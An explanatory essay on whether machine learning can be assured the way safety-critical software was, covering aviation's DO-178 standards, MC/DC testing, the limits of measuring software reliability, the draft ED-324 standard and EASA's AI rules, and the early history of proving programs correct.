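# Can machine learning be made safe the way safety-critical software was, and how long would it take?

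## What the comparison with safety-critical software claims

Safety-critical software, such as the software that flies airliners, brakes trains and shuts down nuclear reactors, can kill or injure people or do great damage if it fails. The first programmers who wrote it had no accepted way to show that a program was safe. Mathematicians, toolmakers, standards bodies and regulators developed one over several decades. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system gets its behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's instructions. It is now used in cars, aircraft and hospitals, but nobody yet has an equivalent way to show that it is safe. Whether it can be made safe the way safety-critical software was depends on how similar the two are.

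Aviation shows how safe a system that relies on safety-critical software can become. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, estimates that at that rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Software is only one contributor to that record.

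### The vocabulary, on a train door

A door interlock keeps a train's doors locked while the train moves, and cuts power to the motors while any door is open. Suppose a small program does this job, using a speed sensor and a switch on each door.

The interlock exists because of a hazard, which is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is a train moving with a door open, which causes harm only if somebody falls out. To rule out the hazard, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. This specification requires that the doors stay locked whenever the speed is above zero, and that the motors get no power unless every door switch reads "closed".

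Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. For a program this small, the check can cover every case. A train with 16 doors, each open or closed, and a speed that is either zero or not, has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible combinations of readings. If the program keeps no memory of earlier readings, a computer can test it on all of them. For larger programs, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the program meets its specification in every case, which they call formal verification.

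Validation checks whether a specification captures what people need. This specification does not. A coat can catch in a door while the switch still reads "closed", and the rules let the doors open on the wrong side of a stationary train, onto the next track. *Academic Legitimacy of the Software Engineering Discipline* (Berry, 1992) uses "correct" to mean only that a program behaves consistently with its specification, so a program with both faults would still count as correct. The French firm GEC Alsthom used proof on control software for the country's 6,000 electric trains. Fernando Mejia, who managed its formal development section, said in *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) that the firm still needed ordinary tests, partly because proof cannot show that software will handle real-world surprises.

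Sensors stick and wires break, so engineers also estimate a failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation or per mile. For the most critical subsystems, they aim for a rate below one in a billion (10⁻⁹). At one failure per billion hours, a device would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing dangerously. The acceptable rate depends on how bad the failure would be and how much risk society will tolerate. Many standards therefore assign components assurance levels, which set how much evidence each component needs. On the four-level scale that the National Academies committee describes, traffic lights could be level 1 and the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces level 4.

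Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and the evidence which that work produces. In many industries, engineers gather the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The process behind it often follows the "V-model", in which engineers work down one arm of the V from requirements to detailed design and code, then up the other, testing first the parts and then the whole against the matching stage of the design.

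### What changes when a component learns

Suppose the railway tries to solve the trapped-coat problem with a camera and a neural network that judges whether the doorway is clear. Engineers collect pictures of doorways, and people label each one "clear" or "blocked". A training algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures the network's errors on those pictures. There may be millions or billions of these parameters. No engineer wrote the rule that the network uses to classify a picture, and none can work it out by reading the parameters.

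Learned components also lack the detailed written specification that each component has in traditional design. According to the National Academies committee, their specification is a set of training examples. "Blocked" means whatever the algorithm found in common among the pictures with that label. A network that makes no errors on its training pictures may still make errors on new ones. Theorems bound such errors, but they rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice. For example, low winter sun or an unfamiliar kind of pushchair can make a doorway look unlike anything in the training data. Current methods also have trouble recognising when this has happened.

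The committee illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best algorithm it cites classifies 97.0 percent of them correctly, while the committee gives 99.9999999 percent as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a rate per picture and safety engineers usually measure failures per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so an error rate of 3 percent would mean about 1,000 errors an hour. Most would do no harm, and a system that pooled successive pictures would catch some of them. The size of the gap therefore depends on the rest of the system. The committee would have engineers add other sensors and fault detection until the whole system reaches a failure rate that the network cannot reach alone. This fits a wider view that people should assure systems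 rather than models.

### The argument and its third premise

Set out in steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Safety-critical software once lacked any accepted means of assurance.
2. Mathematics, tools, standards and institutions supplied those means.
3. Machine learning lacks them now, and it resembles early safety-critical software in the respects that matter.
4. So, with time, machine learning will acquire them too.

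The opening premise has good support. In 1968 a NATO conference popularised the phrase "software engineering" because its participants thought the field did not yet deserve it. They judged software to be fine in many areas but unfit for uses on which lives depended. The standards that now govern software in aircraft, cars and railway signalling support the second premise. But that progress also required people to do the work and somebody to pay or force them to do it, a condition that the word "time" in the conclusion obscures.

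The third premise is the most doubtful. Its first half is easy to accept because many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it. The claim of resemblance is harder to accept, since at least five differences could undermine it.

The lack of specifications may be the most serious obstacle for machine learning. Verification means checking a system against a specification, and nobody can define a blocked doorway in terms of pixels. Early programmers often worked from poor specifications, but they could in principle have written better ones.

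Large neural networks are also opaque. Reviewers of 1960s software relied on being able to follow code that another person had written line by line, however tangled the program was. Reviewers currently cannot find the errors or gaps in what a large network has learned by inspecting its internals.

Another difference is generality. An interlock has one job and must work in a short list of conditions, called its operational domain. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, isn't trained for a single task and people use it for many, so nobody can list all the conditions in which it must work. The National Academies committee concluded that existing verification methods cannot feasibly scale up to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models.

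An adversary can choose when to make a system fail, whereas a worn switch fails by chance. Researchers made AlexNet, the network whose 2012 success popularised deep learning, classify a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich by altering the image too slightly for the eye to notice. Conventional software has attackers too, so this is a difference of degree. But a programmer can usually fix a flaw in conventional software by correcting the faulty line of code, while a network has no such line to correct.

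The last difference is that machine-learning systems change faster. Developers often replace one version with another, and evidence about the old version is less reliable for the new one. The committee described its findings as a snapshot of knowledge at the end of 2024.

Opacity and adversaries mean that assurance takes more work, and speed leaves less time for it. Generality and missing specifications are more fundamental problems, because they leave it unclear what anyone would be assuring.

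### How engineering disciplines arise

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed a mechanism for the second premise. In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, Shaw (1990) examined older fields of engineering to see what software engineering might become. She judged that it was not yet a true engineering discipline but had the potential to be one.

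In her account, a field begins as a craft. Virtuosos and talented amateurs work by intuition and brute force, waste materials, and pass on what they know slowly and casually. Once people make the product for sale, skilled craftsmen take over, following established procedures and watching costs. Commercial production raises problems that these procedures cannot solve, which prompts people to develop a science. When the science is good enough to guide design, educated professionals can analyse a product before they build it, and the field has become engineering. One sign of the change is that ordinary people can do work that once required a virtuoso.

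Shaw's lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, illustrate the stages with bridges. Roman builders learned from failure and repair and did not use mathematics to determine a bridge's size or shape, yet their construction methods lasted into the nineteenth century. Renaissance builders had rules of thumb about proportion, such as making one dimension of a bridge a quarter of its height. Commerce then required longer spans and lighter structures, which iron made possible. The Iron Bridge at Coalbrookdale was built in 1779, and the Dee Bridge, a cast-iron railway bridge at Chester, collapsed in 1847.

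Before there could be a theory, people had to work out how forces combine and how materials bend. Varignon and Newton dealt with the first problem in the late seventeenth century by founding statics, and Coulomb and Navier later dealt with the second. Shaw thinks the hardest part was identifying the right basic concepts, such as force. The work also needed new mathematics. Engineers had tables of material properties by about 1750, formal analysis of a bridge structure by about 1850 and a systematic theory by about 1950. Pennsylvania's transport department now requires engineers to use its automated design software for simple bridges.

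The dates should temper any optimism the model inspires. Statics was about 150 years old when the Dee Bridge fell, so a sound theory had existed for generations without yet protecting the people on the train. According to Shaw's slides, ideas in software mature much faster, taking 15 to 20 years to go from basic research to popular use. But she drew her pattern only from fields that did become engineering, so it cannot show how often a craft fails to do so.

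In a 2015 talk reported in InfoQ's *Software* (2015), Shaw said that the software field could not yet consistently assure the quality that the public expects of engineers. She saw the greatest need for this assurance in systems that run unattended and can fail catastrophically, such as medical implants and self-driving cars.

### What software never achieved

Shaw took the doubt further in a July 2026 keynote to FSE, a software engineering research conference. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that the field has never reached full correctness and mostly does not try to. Programmers "satisfice", working until the result is good enough for the problem at hand. Complete proof is usually too expensive, and even when it isn't, it covers only what somebody thought to write down.

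Her example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986. The requirement read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The system engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant values in the software, such as a valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the program left the valve as it was and the reactor overheated. Verifying the program against the programmers' interpretation would not have revealed the error.

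If Shaw is right, the second premise implies less than it seems to. Engineers found ways to be confident enough in software for a particular use, and machine learning would only need to match that. But she also thinks machine learning starts from a worse position. She writes that the statistical foundation of large language models "cannot support the hard assurances needed by the safety engineering process". She cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who thinks machine learning no longer fits the V-model because it offers probabilities and the V-model requires rigour.

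Shaw grants that software engineers know uncertainty well, but holds that the statistical basis of language models is different in kind from the sources they are used to, such as the physical properties of devices or variation in the input data. Safety engineers have always worked with probabilities, such as failure rates, but the door example supports her distinction. Engineers can measure how often a type of switch sticks and expect the next thousand switches to behave much the same. A network's errors are harder to predict because they cluster in situations its training data missed, and nobody has a list of those situations.

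Her objection applies less to language models that write programs, a common use of AI and the subject of much of the keynote. Engineers can test a program and try to prove it correct whether a person or a model wrote it. The difficulty is greatest when the learned model itself does the critical job, as it would in the doorway camera.

Shaw would replace the all-or-nothing specification with "credentials", records that list a property, its value, the value's source and how much to trust it. A credential for a program's response time might hold a requirement of 10 milliseconds or less, a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 that deserves high trust, and an observation of 9 ± 5 that deserves little. Engineers would then decide how much confidence each use demands and choose the cheapest set of techniques that provides it, treating AI the same as everything else. This requires a catalogue of techniques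 that does not exist, and Shaw leaves it as an open problem for the field.

### A new discipline, and how to judge progress towards it

The National Academies committee also doubts that the old methods will be enough for machine learning. Its Finding 4-1 is that engineers cannot safely build machine learning into physical systems without "a new engineering discipline" that combines machine learning with systems engineering. Machine learning researchers, who mostly study components in isolation, would have to consider whole systems, and safety engineers would have to accept inherently statistical components. The committee had cars, medical robots and power grids in mind, and did not focus on chatbots.

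The committee's research agenda shows that the work is at an early stage. Engineers still lack good tools for stating what data a component needs, a general method for expressing how uncertain a complex prediction is, and practical ways to stop a network from learning coincidences in its data as if they were causes. In Shaw's terms, products are already on sale while much of the science is missing. As a precedent, the committee points to the programmes on computer-controlled physical systems that US agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, funded from the start of this century. That science developed because governments made it a priority and paid for it, not simply because time passed.

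The finding does not settle whether or when the new discipline will come. The history of particular systems is better evidence on that than the general argument, provided we ask the same four questions about each one. Did people show that a component was safe, that a whole system was safe, or only that it met a specification? What evidence did they use? How many years had passed since the technology or technique first appeared? Who forced the work or paid for it?

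## Aircraft software: the rules built since 1982 and their extension to machine learning

Civil aviation is a good first case because the industry has already built rules for ordinary software and is now trying to do the same for machine-learning components. Its engineers began writing the first set of rules in 1980, and a new committee has been drafting the second since 2019.

The rules for ordinary software are in DO-178. RTCA publishes it and is an American not-for-profit body that advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent as ED-12. Regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers rather than software by itself, but an aircraft's maker has to satisfy them about the software on board. The main way to do that is to follow DO-178, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst,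 Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide by engineers from NASA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the FAA.

### Four issues in thirty years

An RTCA committee took less than two years, from May 1980 to January 1982, to produce the original DO-178. Elliott, a Boeing engineer, tells the history in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011). DO-178 was a collection of best practices that divided software into critical, essential and non-essential. Applicants had to meet its intent, but it set no specific objectives. Its users soon agreed that it needed revision, because it left out the software development process and did not make clear which documents the authorities needed to see.

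Another committee wrote DO-178A between 1983 and 1985, which set strict requirements for the development process and its documentation. Many companies then began putting software into aircraft electronics for the first time and did not understand how to satisfy the rules. Entire projects failed because companies and certification authorities misunderstood each other, and authorities in different regions applied the rules differently.

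DO-178B, which appeared in 1992 after three years of work, was a complete rewrite. It sorted software into five levels, tied testing to written requirements, and defined more exactly what developers had to do and record. The industry had taken three attempts and 12 years to reach this version, which then lasted for almost 20 years.

In 2004 the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both wanted DO-178B updated. The committee that took on the job thought the standard already balanced effort and confidence well, so it aimed to improve the rules "without raising the bar", as *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) records. DO-178C followed in December 2011. The changes to the core text were fairly modest, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, and most of the new material went into four companion documents. These cover software tools, software developed from models,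 object-oriented programming, and formal methods, which let developers offer mathematical proof as evidence.

Writing the aircraft guidance for a single technique, object-oriented programming, took 11 years. The technique builds programs from reusable types of object, and programmers in other industries already used it widely when a group from NASA, Boeing and other organizations started writing the guidance in 2000. That effort stopped in 2005. A new group took over, made little progress for two years, and then changed its members and its direction. The guidance came out with DO-178C in 2011.

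Committees of volunteers wrote all four versions by consensus. The pressure came from regulators, because a company cannot sell an airliner they refuse to certify.

### Levels, requirements and code

Engineers set a program's level by assessing the safety of the whole system and judging how bad the result would be if the software failed. The examples in this table follow Elliott, and the testing criteria follow Hayhurst and colleagues.

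| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: a crash | The fuel system stops feeding the engines | Every statement, every decision both ways, and MC/DC (explained below) |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew under severe strain | The brakes act late on landing | Every statement and every decision both ways |
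| C | Major: significant, but nobody dies | Fire-suppression gas enters the cabin when there is no fire | Every statement |
| D | Minor: noticeable | A navigation database is unavailable and the crew change route | No set amount |
| E | None | An emergency beacon fails | No set amount |

Testing starts from the requirements. Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and then into low-level ones detailed enough to write code from. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check each requirement. At levels A to C the tests must cover both sets of requirements, and at level D only the high-level ones. DO-178C added a requirement to keep a separate record of these links, according to Patmos Engineering's *DO-178B and DO-178C Differences*.

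Tracing in both directions reveals requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for. Nobody will have written a test for such code, and it may do something nobody intended, so developers also measure which parts of the code run during the tests. If some part never runs, the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the code should not be there.

They need this measurement because programmers can write different code from the same requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to monitor a red stop light. One programmer might check whether the red lamp is on, and another might check that the green and yellow lamps are both off. Both programs give the same result while the light works, but in a power cut the second will report red because all the lamps are off. A tester who has read only the requirement does not know which program is on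 the aircraft.

Leslie Johnson, in a practitioner's account of DO-178B, explains that developers must be able to show that they carried out each process and corrected it when necessary. Someone must also check every document, review, analysis and test for accuracy and completeness, usually against a checklist that goes into the certification records. The amount of evidence required depends only on how critical the software is.

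### Testing a decision: MC/DC

The hardest test criterion, which applies only at level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision combines conditions, each either true or false, into one result. Testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

Spoilers are panels on a wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift and help the brakes. Suppose they may open only if the left wheels (A) and the right wheels (B) both carry weight, or if the wheels are spinning fast (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C". Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

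| Test | A: left wheels loaded | B: right wheels loaded | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | open |
| 2 | false | true | false | shut |
| 3 | true | false | false | shut |
| 4 | true | false | true | open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the spoilers would open in test 2 and reveal the mistake.

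In general, a decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. The saving is small here, but it grows quickly as *n* increases. Hayhurst and colleagues report that about four fifths of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five level A systems from 1995 had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, running every combination of 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

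The smaller set of tests can miss errors. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "A and (B or C)". All four tests would still pass and a coverage tool would report complete MC/DC, yet the spoilers would stay shut whenever the left wheels carried no weight. A test written from the requirement that spinning wheels alone are enough would catch the error. For this reason, DO-178B requires developers to write tests from the requirements and use MC/DC only to measure how thorough those tests were.

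Coverage also cannot show that the requirement is right, however complete it is. Lufthansa flight 2904, Elliott's example of a level B failure, landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft was an Airbus A320, which had a spoiler rule of roughly this form. One side touched down well before the other and the wheels were slow to spin up, so the spoilers stayed shut for several seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had followed its rule, which did not allow for such a landing.

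In a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many aviation developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Why the rules do not measure a failure rate

Levels A to E do not measure how often software fails. Software does not wear out as a switch does, and its faults are present from the first day. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it still makes sense to speak of a failure rate, because a faulty program fails only when it receives an input that triggers the fault, and inputs arrive from the outside world more or less at random.

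The industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains, so it relies on a development process with steps for finding and removing them. A higher level requires more of these steps. Software that has been through more checks should fail less often, but a level A certificate does not establish how much less often.

Testing cannot supply the missing number, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Suppose it has run for T hours without failing. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

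e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

To show in this way that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The formula also assumes that the test conditions match those in service and that nobody changes the program in the meantime. The same arithmetic applies when developers of driverless cars offer road miles as evidence.

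Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A program that met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing on a single machine. Testing it on 10,000 machines at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and they thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten machines.

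They also examined a shortcut. Programs usually get more reliable as people remove bugs, so a tester might fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. In one experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as the programmers removed six bugs. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of failure of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. This figure matches the earlier one by coincidence. Estimates for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

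Their exception is software that acts rarely and is quick to test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Flight controls read their inputs ten or more times a second, so the exception doesn't cover them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* after considering a wider range of evidence: testing, growth models, models of a system's structure, and informal arguments from good engineering practice. In their view, combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that official requirements for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ had prompted the 1993 paper.

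Ashmore (2014), a British defence scientist, partly disagrees. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* he shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case. Because they cannot do so in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and he worries that a company that only follows the standard will miss chances to reduce risk. His objection concerns how much to measure where measurement is possible, and he does not show that engineers could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for a flight-control program.

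### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by duplicating it. If they could do the same with software, they might reach the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour without testing for it directly. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/T rule, showing this takes 300,000 hours of testing per program, which is feasible on a few dozen machines. If the failures are independent, the chance that both programs fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, below the target.

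The argument holds only if the two programs fail independently. If just 1 percent of each program's failures come from a mistake that both teams made, the two will fail together about once in ten million hours, which is 100 times too often.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same ones.

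The experiment used students and a small problem, so its numbers do not carry over to aircraft, but it does mean that nobody can simply assume programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that matter. To confirm that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run the pair for billions of hours, and the second program was meant to make such long testing unnecessary.

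Using two different programs can still make a system safer when nobody can say by how much. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood propose a design in which engineers make one program highly reliable and support the other with a different kind of argument, so they do not have to estimate how far the two depend on each other. This redundancy would also suit machine learning if a simple conventional program checked a network, because two networks trained on the same pictures would probably fail on the same inputs.

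### What the safety record can and cannot show

Regulators certified aircraft that depended on software before anyone had solved these problems. The A320, which entered service in 1988, relied on computers for critical functions more than any earlier civil aircraft. Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitted in *Design for Validation* that he and his colleagues could not establish "to a fully verifiable level" that the A320's software had no errors, though his authority had certified the aircraft. *Design for Validation* includes the judgement that the step was probably premature.

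In 2022, the fatality risk from all causes was 0.11 per million flights, so the risk from software could not have been higher. This is good evidence that airliners with certified software are safe enough for their use when taken as whole systems, including pilots and backups.

The record is much weaker evidence about any one program. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft with identical software, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century without a software failure to reach three billion hours, and the makers would revise the software many times before then. A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to assume. If an engineer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of another T hours without one is only one half.

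It is even harder to tell how much of the safety is due to the rules, because nobody flies a comparable fleet of airliners with uncertified software. Redundant hardware, trained crews and accident investigations that lead the industry to correct causes also contribute to safety, so DO-178 could be responsible for much of the safety record or for little of it. Certified software can meet its specification exactly and still contribute to a disaster, as it did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

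DO-178 therefore sets a lower bar for machine learning than the figure of 10⁻⁹ suggests. Nobody showed that aircraft software met that figure before it flew. Regulators accepted evidence that people had specified the software carefully, traced it to its requirements, reviewed it and tested it. Developers cannot produce most of this evidence in its usual form for a learned component.

### A committee for machine learning

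Aircraft makers want machine learning for jobs that conventional programming handles badly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering society that publishes many aerospace standards, set up a joint committee to work out how to certify such systems.

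The committee's first task was to list what was wrong with the existing rules. Its terms of reference gave it six months to publish the list (EUROCAE, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*), but the 61-page "statement of concerns", SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, came out in April 2021. The committee summarised the concerns in a presentation to the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Machine learning breaks with three practices under the existing rules: engineers work from knowledge that they have put into requirements and models, people design software so that others can understand and audit it, and source code traces back to the system's purpose.

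Older criteria such as MC/DC fit neural networks badly. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with very few decisions. Processing a single picture may execute almost every line, so even a useless network could pass a coverage test. The network's behavior depends on its parameters, which coverage tools do not examine.

The committee's draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. Its central idea is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. If an aircraft used a camera to find the runway, the constituent would contain the network and the code that crops and scales each picture for it. The code that compares the network's output with the aircraft's other navigation instruments would stay outside the constituent,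 under DO-178C. Engineers can therefore apply the new methods only to the constituent and keep their existing methods for the rest of the aircraft.

Inside the boundary, developers must meet objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model, and the number of objectives depends on how bad a failure would be. The committee also relies on measured performance, a change from DO-178. It considers safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Regulators gave up on measuring failure rates for ordinary software and examined the process instead. They can learn less from the process with a network, so they have to rely more on measurement.

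The first issue is restricted in two ways. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. This excludes an aircraft that keeps learning in flight, and any system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The draft also goes no higher than level C, or the equivalent for air traffic control, so designers cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Elliott sums up level C as "nobody gets killed", so the standard would allow machine learning only where lives do not directly depend on it.

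The committee explains the ceiling as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The time needed for testing also supports the choice. Aviation engineers commonly allow a major failure, which corresponds to level C, about once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/T rule, showing that a system meets this limit takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 machines could complete in about four months. The same machines would need 3,400 years to show that a system meets the limit for level A. But the hours count only if the tests resemble real flights, and a network's errors cluster in the conditions that its developers did not think to include.

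Agreeing on even this much has been slow. An SAE ballot on the draft, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned another ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August to mid-September 2025. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. In early December 2026 the standard was still unpublished, and EUROCAE's page for the committee described it as a draft with a target date of December 31.

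If the committee meets that date, the first issue will have taken about seven years. DO-178 took less than two, but it had no specific objectives and needed replacing almost at once. DO-178C also took about seven years, with a larger committee and a mature text to start from. A better comparison may be the 12 years the industry took to get from its first meeting to DO-178B. The committee plans a second issue covering more kinds of machine learning, and EUROCAE lists follow-on reports for mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, worked examples and supporting information. None of these is specifically about levels A and B.

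### EASA's rules

A standard is of little use to a company until regulators accept it, and regulators are still deciding what to require. On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. EASA presents the rules as a response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, so the pressure to act came partly from legislators outside aviation.

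EASA sorts AI by how much people delegate to it. In its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as AI that assists a person, Level 2 as AI that acts under human oversight, and Level 3 as AI that may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the letters A to E, and engineers would need to know both grades, because a Level 1 system could still do great harm if a pilot trusted its bad advice.

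The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). One system of the kind EASA has in mind, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference, helps a crew organise information and compare options. Its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

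EASA acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe what a learned system does, and asks for evidence about the data, the training and the system's performance after it enters service. It also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, likewise argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding, and objects to "black box" systems whose decisions people cannot follow. Taken strictly, that objection would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed.

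The November text is a general framework and does not yet include specific requirements for makers of cockpit equipment, for example. A second proposal will apply it to the separate branches of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on the November text. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, which it had planned for 2026.

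EASA's exploratory work is further ahead. In June 2026 it released a draft concept paper, which was open for comment until August 12, that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems, and symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic. Level 3 could include operations in which the human user is not present (EASA, 2026).

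## Proving programs correct: from the first papers to working systems

Formal verification, which means proving a program correct, covers even the inputs that no tester thought to try. *How can we reason about software* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. It became a general method only in the late 1960s, and by 1998 driverless trains in Paris depended on it.

### Floyd, Hoare and the largest integer

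In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) showed how to prove things about programs drawn as flowcharts. The programmer writes a statement on each arrow, such as "i is at most n", which should be true whenever the program passes along that arrow. The programmer then proves, for each box, that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out will be too. If the proof works for every box, the statement at the exit is true whenever the program gets there, however many steps it took. Floyd suggested that programmers might label only a few arrows and leave a computer to fill in and prove the rest. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the work.

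In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the same idea to the text of a program. The basic unit, now called a Hoare triple, has the form P {Q} R. It means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. For example:

x ≥ 0 { y := x + 1 } y > 0

The middle part calculates x + 1 and stores the result in y. Hoare's rule for such a step is that whatever should be true of y afterwards must be true of x + 1 beforehand. Replacing y with x + 1 turns "y > 0" into "x + 1 > 0". If x is at least 0, then x + 1 is greater than 0, so this short argument proves the triple for infinitely many values of x.

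On a real machine the triple can be false. Computers often store integers in 32 bits, which can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. If x has that value, most processors calculate x + 1 as −2,147,483,648, which is not greater than 0. Hoare's rule is still sound, but the arithmetic is wrong because "if x ≥ 0 then x + 1 > 0" is true of whole numbers and not of 32-bit integers. Adding the condition that x is below the maximum makes the triple true.

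Hoare described three ways a machine might handle overflow. The program might never complete the operation, the machine might return the largest number again, or it might go back to 0. The example is true on the first two machines and false on the third, though it is true on the first only because a triple holds for any program that does not finish. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled wanting axioms weak enough to suit the varied hardware of the time. The original paper therefore left the choice open, and a proof that depended on one kind of overflow had to state it as a condition. A proof is about a model of a machine, and it applies to a real machine only where the model matches it.

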